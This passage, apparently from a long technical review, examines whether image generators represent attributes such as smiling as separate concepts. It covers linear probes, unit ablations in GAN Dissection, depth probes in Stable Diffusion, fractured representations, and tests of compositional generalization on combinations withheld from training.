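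The layer matters just as much in image generators, since Karras and colleagues found different separability scores for W and Z. The dataset matters because a vector that works on portraits like those in CelebA may fail on other pictures.

Their second distinction separates two claims that papers often run together. One is that an attribute is readable from a representation. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer for an input $x$ and $A(x)$ the attribute's true value. The attribute is linearly readable if some weights $W$ and $b$ keep the average error below a stated tolerance:

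$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; A(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The other claim is that later computation uses this information. An edit tests this claim by replacing $h(x)$ with a modified version and checking whether the output changes accordingly, while a probe tests the first claim. Neither result implies the other, because a network can carry information it never uses.

An edit succeeds only if the intended change appears in the generated image. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations $h$ raises the reading of a probe along $v$, $v \cdot h$, by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$ regardless of what the rest of the network does, so a higher reading is not evidence that the edit worked.

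In a GAN, the latent code determines the whole image, so it must contain information about whether the face is smiling. The only open question is whether a linear probe can extract it. The generator almost certainly uses this information too, at least for some directions, because the code is its only source for a smile (apart from any extra noise inputs). An edit also shows that the generator responds to the particular direction being edited, and in roughly the same way from many starting codes.

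A successful edit along $v$ is not enough to show that the model represents $A$ as $v$. Many vectors make nearly the same edit, and a vector can produce smiles without being the direction that distinguishes smiling faces from neutral ones in ordinary pictures. Suppose that codes are standard Gaussian and that the smile score is $m \cdot z$, where $m$ is a unit vector. Let $n$ be another unit vector at 60 degrees to $m$. A long enough step along $n$ makes any face smile, but three quarters of the ordinary variance in the smile score is independent of a code's position along $n$.

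A swap can tell the two vectors apart. Take the code $z_b$ of one face and the code $z_s$ of another, and give the first face the second one's component along $n$:

$$z' = z_b + (n \cdot z_s - n \cdot z_b)\, n$$

This swap is the one-dimensional case of an intervention that Lee and colleagues describe for language models. Swapping the component along $m$ transfers the entire difference in smile score between the two faces, while swapping the component along $n$ transfers on average only $(m \cdot n)^2$ of it, or a quarter. The swap also keeps the component along $n$ within its usual range, whereas an editor who picks $\alpha$ freely can push the code well beyond it.

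A defensible version of step 3 would report both kinds of evidence and claim little beyond them. Shen and colleagues' results support saying that, in a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a linear probe on codes in Z predicts a classifier's smile label for 78.5 percent of faces without extreme scores, and that moving along the probe's normal raises the classifier's smile score by 0.60 on average. The probe's accuracy is evidence about whether smiling can be read from the codes, and the change in score is evidence about whether the generator uses that information. These results would not support the further claim that the model has a concept of smiling.

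### Removing windows and adding doors

Step 4 is about what happens inside the generator, so it makes sense to look at its internal units. In 2015, Radford and colleagues tried to stop a bedroom generator from drawing windows. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated pictures and trained a logistic regression to predict, from the activations of one late layer, whether a position was inside a box. They then switched off the 200 feature maps with positive weights at every position and generated new pictures.

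Most of the windows disappeared. The generator often replaced them with something similar, such as a door or a mirror, and kept the overall layout of the room much the same. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator had separated its representation of objects from that of the scene. But they did not report how many windows disappeared, or switch off 200 other maps for comparison. Removing so many maps also lowered image quality, so the effect was not limited to windows.

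Three years later, in *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did a more careful version with Progressive GANs trained on pictures of rooms and churches. They reasoned that every layer must contain the information about every visible object, since the rest of the network makes the picture from that layer alone. They asked whether a small set of units carries an object while the other units hardly affect it.

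First they compared each unit's activation map with the regions that a segmentation network labelled as objects such as tables, sofas and trees. In a dining room model, one unit matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living room model, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

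A unit can be active wherever a tree appears without causing the tree to appear. Bau and colleagues therefore tested for causation by forcing a set of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measuring how much of the picture the object covered in each case. For each kind of object, they used optimisation to find the 20 units with the greatest effect, then changed those same units in every picture.

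In a conference room model, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows across 1,000 randomly generated pictures. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that a conference room always has chairs, so the generator never learned to leave them out. Bedroom windows were similarly hard to remove. Another possibility is that more than 20 units contribute to tables and chairs, since the dining room model had 31 table units.

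In a related use of the method, they also ran the control that the 2015 experiment lacked. They identified by hand 20 units that caused visible flaws, and switching these off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. They calculated these scores on pictures in which the faulty units were especially active, so the gain for ordinary pictures is probably smaller.

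When Bau and colleagues activated 20 "door" units at one spot on a building in a church picture, a door often appeared there, with a size, colour and style that suited the wall. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers apparently combine the signal with its surroundings and can suppress it. The door units are therefore a cause of doors, but how the model represents a door also depends on what the later layers do.

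These experiments are better evidence for step 4 than a latent edit is, because they identify a small part of the network that most affects one kind of object. They also show that what the units match depends on the layer. In the first layer after the latent code, hardly any units matched an object. Most object matches were in the fourth to seventh layers, and units in late layers mainly matched materials, edges and colours. Even if a vector in Z adds windows, the units for windows may appear only several layers later.

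### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used both kinds of test to study whether Stable Diffusion v1, a diffusion model trained on images without depth information, represents the layout of a scene. They looked for representations of which pixels belong to the main object and how near each pixel is to the viewer. They generated 1,000 images and kept 617, discarding the rest for reasons that included corruption and the lack of a clear object or any depth. Two existing vision networks supplied the labels for both properties.

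Linear probes then predicted both properties from the activations of self-attention layers. For the intervention, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline sideways and vertically by 90 to 120 pixels in a 512-pixel picture. Keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, they adjusted the activations in the first five denoising steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the model finish the picture. They repeated this for depth, adjusting activations in the first three steps.

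| Comparison | Overlap of main object (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Probe on the same network with random weights | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Edited pictures against the requested layout | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Unedited pictures against the requested layout | 0.46 | 1.02 |

The first two rows test readability. The random network is an important baseline because a probe with thousands of inputs can find accidental patterns almost anywhere. The probe could also outline the main object after only two of the 15 steps, when the decoded image was still so noisy that a dedicated segmentation network found nothing in it.

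The last two rows test whether the model uses the representation, with about 1,850 edits for each property and no selection of the best ones. The edited pictures were clearly closer to the requested layout, though an overlap of 0.69 means many objects were still partly out of place. The baseline is the unedited picture rather than an equally large random change to the activations, which is a minor weakness because a random change would rarely move an object to a place chosen in advance.

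This intervention is closely related to an attribute direction. For a linear probe with two classes, the gradient at every grid position lies along the same vector, the difference between the probe's two sets of weights, and only its size and sign vary. The optimiser that Chen and colleagues used rescales each entry separately, so the actual steps need not have followed this vector exactly. Still, the result supports the view that two properties can be read linearly from named layers of one model, and that the model uses them in that form. It does not show that the network computes depth by the same mechanism for rooms, streets and faces.

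### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines that gap between a working intervention and a single mechanism by comparing networks that draw the same picture in very different ways. Each network draws only one image. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Because there are so few inputs, one can also display the activity of every hidden unit as an image.

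One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by viewing 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and wiring. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' final pictures look identical.

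The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull become symmetric only in the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

To see how this affects edits to the picture, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and watched the output, which they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, varying one weight gradually opens the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the picture and almost always break its symmetry. They selected the published examples to show both networks at their best, but the full set of sweeps is available.

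They call the second kind of network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, even in large models with excellent outputs.

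A tiny example shows how two networks can agree on every input and still differ in this way. It builds on a function that Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use for their first experiment, the V-shaped $y = k|x|$. One can compute it as

$$k\,\big[\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big] \quad \text{or} \quad k_1 \max(0, x) + k_2 \max(0, -x)$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = k$, the two versions always give the same output. In the first version, $k$ sets the steepness of both arms of the V, so the V stays symmetric when $k$ changes. The second version is symmetric only because $k_1$ and $k_2$ happen to be equal, and changing either one alone breaks the symmetry.

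Rotating a latent space can hide separate coordinates, so the trained skull network may be just as well organized as the evolved one when seen in a different basis. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because many of the trained network's units show fine patterns unrelated to a skull. They also looked at its principal components and varied all the weights together along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of basis. Only the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways.

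For latent arithmetic, the consequence is stronger than the skull itself suggests. Suppose two generators compute the same function, $G_1(z) = G_2(z)$ for every code $z$. Then for every vector and step size,

$$G_1(z + \alpha v) = G_2(z + \alpha v)$$

because $z + \alpha v$ is just another code. All edits in the input space therefore give identical results in both, even if one generator has a single mechanism for smiles and the other has dozens. The same holds for W and the part of StyleGAN that comes after it. No amount of successful arithmetic on a generator's input can establish step 4, if "a separate concept" means one shared mechanism inside the network. Someone who means only that the generator's responses to the code are orderly can accept step 4, but it then adds little to steps 1 and 2.

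### Why the skull does not settle the matter

The skull is weak evidence about whether large image generators are fractured. The skull network was trained on only one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded treating the two halves alike, because it could fit each half separately without penalty. A generator trained on many thousands of faces may be unable to fit every case separately. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but they leave the answer open.

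The comparison is also uneven. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose offspring looked interesting, which favours networks in which small changes have meaningful effects, while the other network was trained only to match the pixels. The Picbreeder network's better response to weight sweeps is therefore to be expected, and the contrast is better evidence that such differences can occur than that they are typical.

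Kumar and colleagues offer a hint from a large model, ChatGPT's image generator. In early 2025, it could draw a man's hand with one extra thumb but repeatedly failed to do the same for an ape. They interpret this as a sign that the model has two separate procedures for drawing hands. But the same failure would occur if the model used a single procedure and later steps suppressed its effect for apes, much as the door units in *GAN Dissection* produce no door in the sky. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

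More recent work suggests that gradient descent need not produce disordered representations. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the Picbreeder images while repeatedly removing units that duplicated others in the same layer. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. The effect was strongest at a particular depth for each picture and weakened quickly in shallower or deeper networks. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this effect, even when they left the same number of weights.

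Their score is the share of weights that one can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. A weight with no visible effect counts toward the score just as much as one that neatly opens the mouth. The score therefore measures how robust the picture is to changes in the weights, which is only part of what the sweeps were meant to show.

In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but added a second objective. While one network learns to draw a butterfly, a small autoencoder compresses the activity of the first network's hidden units, and the first network is penalized for whatever the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. In the successful runs, the hidden units followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much better than without the penalty, and the picture was nearly the same. The results varied with the random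 starting weights.

The penalty rewards regular activity, so the regular-looking units are partly an expected result. In a second, more independent experiment, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which counting starts again from 0 after 96. With the penalty, it needed a median of 8,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen, compared with 98,000 without it. Sheppard and colleagues have tried the method only on small models, and they describe the evidence about fracture in large language models as contradictory.

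In the same month, Lehman and Stanley asked whether the internal difference has consequences that can't be seen in the original picture. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the untouched part. For the V-shaped function, for example, they trained the networks on only the right arm and tested them on the left. Networks with tidier internals suffered substantially less damage, both on this task and on pictures. This advantage depends on the change fitting the network's existing structure, and even a change that fits can break that structure if it is too large.

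None of these networks has a latent code, so a different experiment would test step 4 most directly. Suppose a face generator has one group of units that draws smiles on women and another that draws them on men, and both respond to the same direction in the code. The smile vector would work on everyone, and a linear probe could easily detect smiling from the code. To tell the two groups apart, one could use only women's faces to find the units whose removal takes away the smile, then switch off the same units for men. If the men still smile, at least two mechanisms in the generator respond to the same smile vector.

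## Combinations absent from the training data

If a smile vector works on both women and men, the generator may have learned smiling as something it can add to any face, or it may have learned smiling women, smiling men, neutral women and neutral men as four separate kinds of face whose codes happen to form a parallelogram. Most latent arithmetic experiments can't distinguish these cases, because the combinations they aim for are common in photographs. CelebA contains about 34,000 smiling men. The 350,000 web faces used for training in the 2015 experiment must have included many too, and almost certainly some women with glasses. The generator therefore already had codes for such faces, and the sum only had to land among them. This shows something about where the codes lie, but it doesn't show that the model can produce a combination absent from its training data.

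### Withholding a combination

A stricter test would remove all smiling men from the training photographs and train a generator on the rest, which would still include smiling women and neutral men but not the combination being tested. Researchers would then compute a smile vector from the women, add it to neutral men, and count how many of the results smile and still look like men. The classifier used for counting should be trained on photographs that include smiling men, because otherwise its mistakes would be hard to separate from the generator's.

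Ordinary GANs are hard to test this way. If smiling men are absent from the training data, the discriminator would classify an image of one as fake, so a perfectly trained GAN would not produce one from any latent code drawn from its prior. Karras and colleagues made the same argument about long-haired men. Autoencoders and conditional diffusion models are easier to test because an experimenter can give them the new combination directly, as an image or a set of labels.

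The difficulty of the test depends on how much the experimenter withholds. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) grade difficulty by the number of factors that a withheld image shares with the most similar training image. If the training set lacks only small blue cubes, a small blue cube still shares two of its three factors with a small blue sphere. If the set also lacks all small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, the small blue cube shares only one factor with any training image. They trained more than 5,000 image classifiers, and accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared factors. Almost every model classified familiar combinations perfectly, and none performed well when the individual values were new as well.

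This scale helps in judging tests on real faces. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) sorts CelebA faces by 14 yes-or-no attributes, trains a diffusion model on 51 combinations of them and withholds 23. A withheld face may still share 13 of the 14 attributes with a training face, which would make it a fairly easy case.

### Disentangled codes that fail

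Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, tested autoencoders on a task that is itself a kind of latent arithmetic. The model receives two pictures and has to redraw the first with one property taken from the second, such as its shape. It encodes both pictures and combines the codes entry by entry:

$$z = (1-c) \odot z_1 + c \odot z_2$$

In the simplest version, $c$ is 1 in the entry for the chosen property and 0 elsewhere. This training produced highly disentangled codes, with alignment scores typically above 0.95 out of 1.

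Three artificial datasets each lacked one range of combinations. In the first, squares never appeared in the right half of the picture. In the second, pill-shaped objects were never blue or purple, and in the third, cylinders were never raised. When the models had to reproduce a withheld combination, they typically got the position or colour right but the shape wrong, drawing an ellipse instead of the square, for example, or a sphere instead of the pill. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports the same pattern for its baseline models, which often drew the shape that had accompanied a given colour in training.

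The errors began in the encoder, which placed the withheld pictures too close to the codes of familiar ones, so the decoder never received the right code. This happened even when Montero and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true values of the factors. The high alignment scores therefore held only for combinations in the training set.

Even when given a correct latent code, a decoder can fail on combinations absent from the training data. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true coordinates $(x, y)$ of a blurred spot that it had to draw. The training pictures covered every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no spot lay in a square region in the middle. For coordinates in that region, the decoder drew several spots, roughly the sum of a picture with the right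 $x$ and a picture with the right $y$.

A model can fail on a withheld combination even if its code is not entangled. The encoder may have assigned the wrong code, the decoder may have produced the wrong image from the right code, or, in a test with attribute vectors, the vector may have been poorly estimated. Giving the decoder the correct code directly, as Liang and colleagues did, separates its errors from the others.

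They also found a remedy, which was to add pictures of a single vertical or horizontal stripe to the training data. Each stripe shows one coordinate on its own. When trained on stripes alone, the network learned to draw both stripes at once for a new pair of coordinates. When the training set also included a few spots, all outside the withheld region, the network drew correct spots inside that region. The number of pictures needed for 90 percent accuracy grew with the cube of the image width for spots alone, but only in proportion to the width when the set included stripes.

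### When each factor adds its own term

Montero and colleagues' models did succeed when the two factors in the withheld combination affected different pixels. For example, the training data contained no warm-coloured floor with a cold-coloured wall, but the models produced the combination correctly. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved a result that helps explain this in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*.

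Their example has two balls that move up and down. If $a$ is the height of the left ball and $b$ that of the right one, an additive decoder sums one picture for each ball:

$$G(a, b) = P(a) + Q(b)$$

Suppose that the training set never shows both balls in the upper half. For a high position $h$ and a low position $l$, the missing picture is

$$G(h,h) = G(h,l) + G(l,h) - G(l,l)$$

because the extra terms $P(l)$ and $Q(l)$ cancel. All three pictures on the right can occur in training. If a learned decoder is also additive, has a separate part of its code for each ball, and reproduces those three pictures, it has to get the fourth right.

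Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a model that reconstructs the training pictures exactly must also separate their parts if, among other conditions, the pictures depend nonlinearly enough on the code and the training positions form one connected region. The heights need not be independent. The guarantee covers new pairings of heights that each occurred in training, but not new heights.

The equation for the missing picture has the same form as the sum for the smiling man, except that it adds pixels. Pixel arithmetic fails here because shape and position are not additive. A square on the left, plus an ellipse on the right, minus an ellipse on the left, leaves an ellipse on the right and remnants of both shapes on the left, rather than a square on the right.

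The blurred spot is an intermediate case. Its brightness is the product of a factor for $x$ and a factor for $y$, so the logarithm of its brightness is the sum of the factors' logarithms. A decoder that added these logarithms and then exponentiated the result would draw the withheld spots correctly, provided it learned the training pictures exactly. Liang and colleagues' network behaved more like a decoder that adds the pictures themselves.

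Without a restriction like this, two decoders can agree on every training image and differ arbitrarily in the missing corner, even if both have disentangled codes. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore conclude that disentanglement alone is not enough for extrapolation. In their two-ball experiment, the additive decoder drew both balls high and an ordinary decoder did not. On the withheld images, a score for how well the code tracked the balls' true heights averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one, over ten runs each.

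Additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another, as glasses hide part of a face, but other designs can handle some of the harder cases. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention, a model that divides a picture among several "slots" and draws each one separately. When the pill appeared in colours it had not been paired with in training, the model's squared error was 9.8, against 180 for an ordinary autoencoder. In this dataset, errors below 20 are usually invisible.

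Slot Attention did less well with new rotations of a heart, possibly because a rotated heart contains small curves and notches that no training picture shows at that angle. The researchers tested this with shapes made of five squares, which have only straight edges and right angles. A simplified version of the model drew familiar shapes at withheld rotations, as well as three shapes it had never seen. With six of the twelve shapes missing from training, the error on the new shapes more than doubled. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

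### How many combinations a diffusion model needs

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a diffusion model on pictures of a single object, labelled by shape, colour and size. Of the eight possible combinations, the training data included only a starting one and the three that differ from it in one property. The model learned to produce the other four, first those that differ from the starting one in two properties and then the one that differs in all three.

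This last ability appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the way probabilities multiply. If the model gets each of three properties right half the time, it gets all three right only 13 percent of the time, but at 90 percent each, the figure is 73 percent. Their accuracy score is also a product of three probabilities, so some of the suddenness comes from the score. The probes used to compute the score were trained on the same restricted data, so they also had to classify combinations missing from it.

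Results have been less encouraging with larger sets of combinations. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used two factors with ten values each and withheld between 10 and 80 of the 100 pairs from training, while keeping every individual value in the training set. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell steadily as they withheld more. The models were most accurate on new pairs of colours for a sphere and a cube, less accurate on colour and number, and least accurate on colour and relative position. With half the pairs missing, mistakes in number were usually off by one, while mistakes in position followed no clear pattern. In a version with realistic objects, the model often drew one object instead of two.

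In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the share of combinations included in the training set. For withheld pairs, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which one of the two factors was correct.

| Factor scored | Paired with | 25% of pairs seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
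| Shape | Colour | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Shape | Position | 13 | 55 | 100 |
| Rotation | Position | 6 | 74 | 100 |
| Number of objects | Colour | 38 | 38 | 97 |
| Shape | Number of objects | 13 | 14 | 10 |

These are averages over six runs, which sometimes differed widely. In the last row, most of the pictures contained touching objects that the scoring program counted as one, so the low figures may be partly due to measurement error.

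With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations raised accuracy, even though each combination had fewer examples. Between 5,000 and 15,000 images, adding more images of the same combinations made no consistent difference. Jeong and colleagues found that more data helped, but their datasets ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 images and their scenes were more complex.

The models had more difficulty with new values than with new pairs of familiar values. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they drew circles reliably up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. An unfamiliar value for one factor could also cause errors in another factor whose value was familiar. In a model with four factors, asking for a position outside the training range reduced shape accuracy from 100 to 32 percent, though an unfamiliar size did not affect shape, colour or position.

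Success on withheld combinations would show that a model can apply what it has learned about an attribute in a setting where it never saw that attribute. A model that had only stored complete combinations could not do this. The evidence is stronger when the training set covers a small share of the combinations and when both attributes affect the same pixels. But success does not show that the model's latent space has a coordinate for each attribute, because one can rotate the space without changing the generated images. The diffusion models in these experiments also receive each attribute as a separate input, so their success doesn't show that they learned to separate the attributes on their own.

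### Linear and orthogonal parts

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a representation must look like if recombination succeeds. Their theorem is about embedding models such as CLIP, which turn pictures into vectors and do not generate anything. Success here means recognising an attribute in an unfamiliar combination. The encoder stays fixed, and linear probes read each attribute from its vectors. They set three requirements:

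1. Divisibility: the probes' boundaries leave a region of the space for every combination of attributes.
2. Transferability: probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify all combinations correctly.
3. Stability: probes trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

A permitted subset can be as small as one starting combination plus one variation for each attribute. For yes-or-no attributes and the usual training method, the requirements imply that the vector of every picture is a sum with one term per attribute,

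$$z = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k$$

and that the change in one term is at right angles to the change in any other.

Two attributes, smiling and glasses, are enough to show why. They give four vectors: neutral, smiling, glasses, and smiling with glasses. For each attribute, training finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between faces that have the attribute and faces that don't. That boundary depends only on the points nearest to it. If the smile boundary must stay the same whichever face we leave out, all four faces must be equally close to it, with each smiling face directly opposite its unsmiling counterpart. The four vectors then form a rectangle, so smiling with glasses equals smiling plus glasses minus neutral, and the smile and glasses directions are perpendicular.

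A probe can misclassify a combination absent from its training data even when the faces form a parallelogram in latent space and the arithmetic is exact. In a two-dimensional example, the neutral face is at $(0,0)$, the smiling one at $(1,0)$, the neutral one with glasses at $(1,1)$, and the smiling one with glasses at $(2,1)$. "Smiling minus neutral plus glasses" gives exactly $(2,1)$. If a smile probe is trained without the neutral face with glasses, the boundary with the widest margin lies halfway between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The probe then classifies everything with a first coordinate above 0.5 as smiling, including the withheld face at $(1,1)$. If glasses instead added $(0,1)$, the withheld face would be at $(0,1)$ and the probe would classify it correctly.

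Existing models have part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues examined CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. In the part of the space the probes use, sums of one term per attribute explained 40 to 60 percent of the variation, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different attributes was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles.

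Probes trained on 10 percent of the combinations also classified new ones more accurately in models with a more additive structure. This is a correlation across models, and the test combinations were withheld only from the probes. The encoders had learned from large image collections that may have contained them. Orthogonal parts can also arise for other reasons. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found them in networks that had learned to predict sequences produced by several independent processes.

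Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for linear probes on a fixed encoder with yes-or-no attributes, showing that linear, orthogonal parts are sufficient for the probes to generalise. This result does not carry over to generators. In one version of Liang and colleagues' experiment, the code consisted of two numbers, one proportional to $x$ and one to $y$. Although this code was perfectly linear and orthogonal, the decoder still drew several spots.

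The theorem doesn't show that a generator needs this structure either. The 2024 model that drew five-square shapes at withheld rotations had no linear code for shape. A nonlinear classifier identified the shape from the model's codes with 98 percent accuracy for combinations in the training data, but only 50 percent for the withheld ones, even though the model drew them well.
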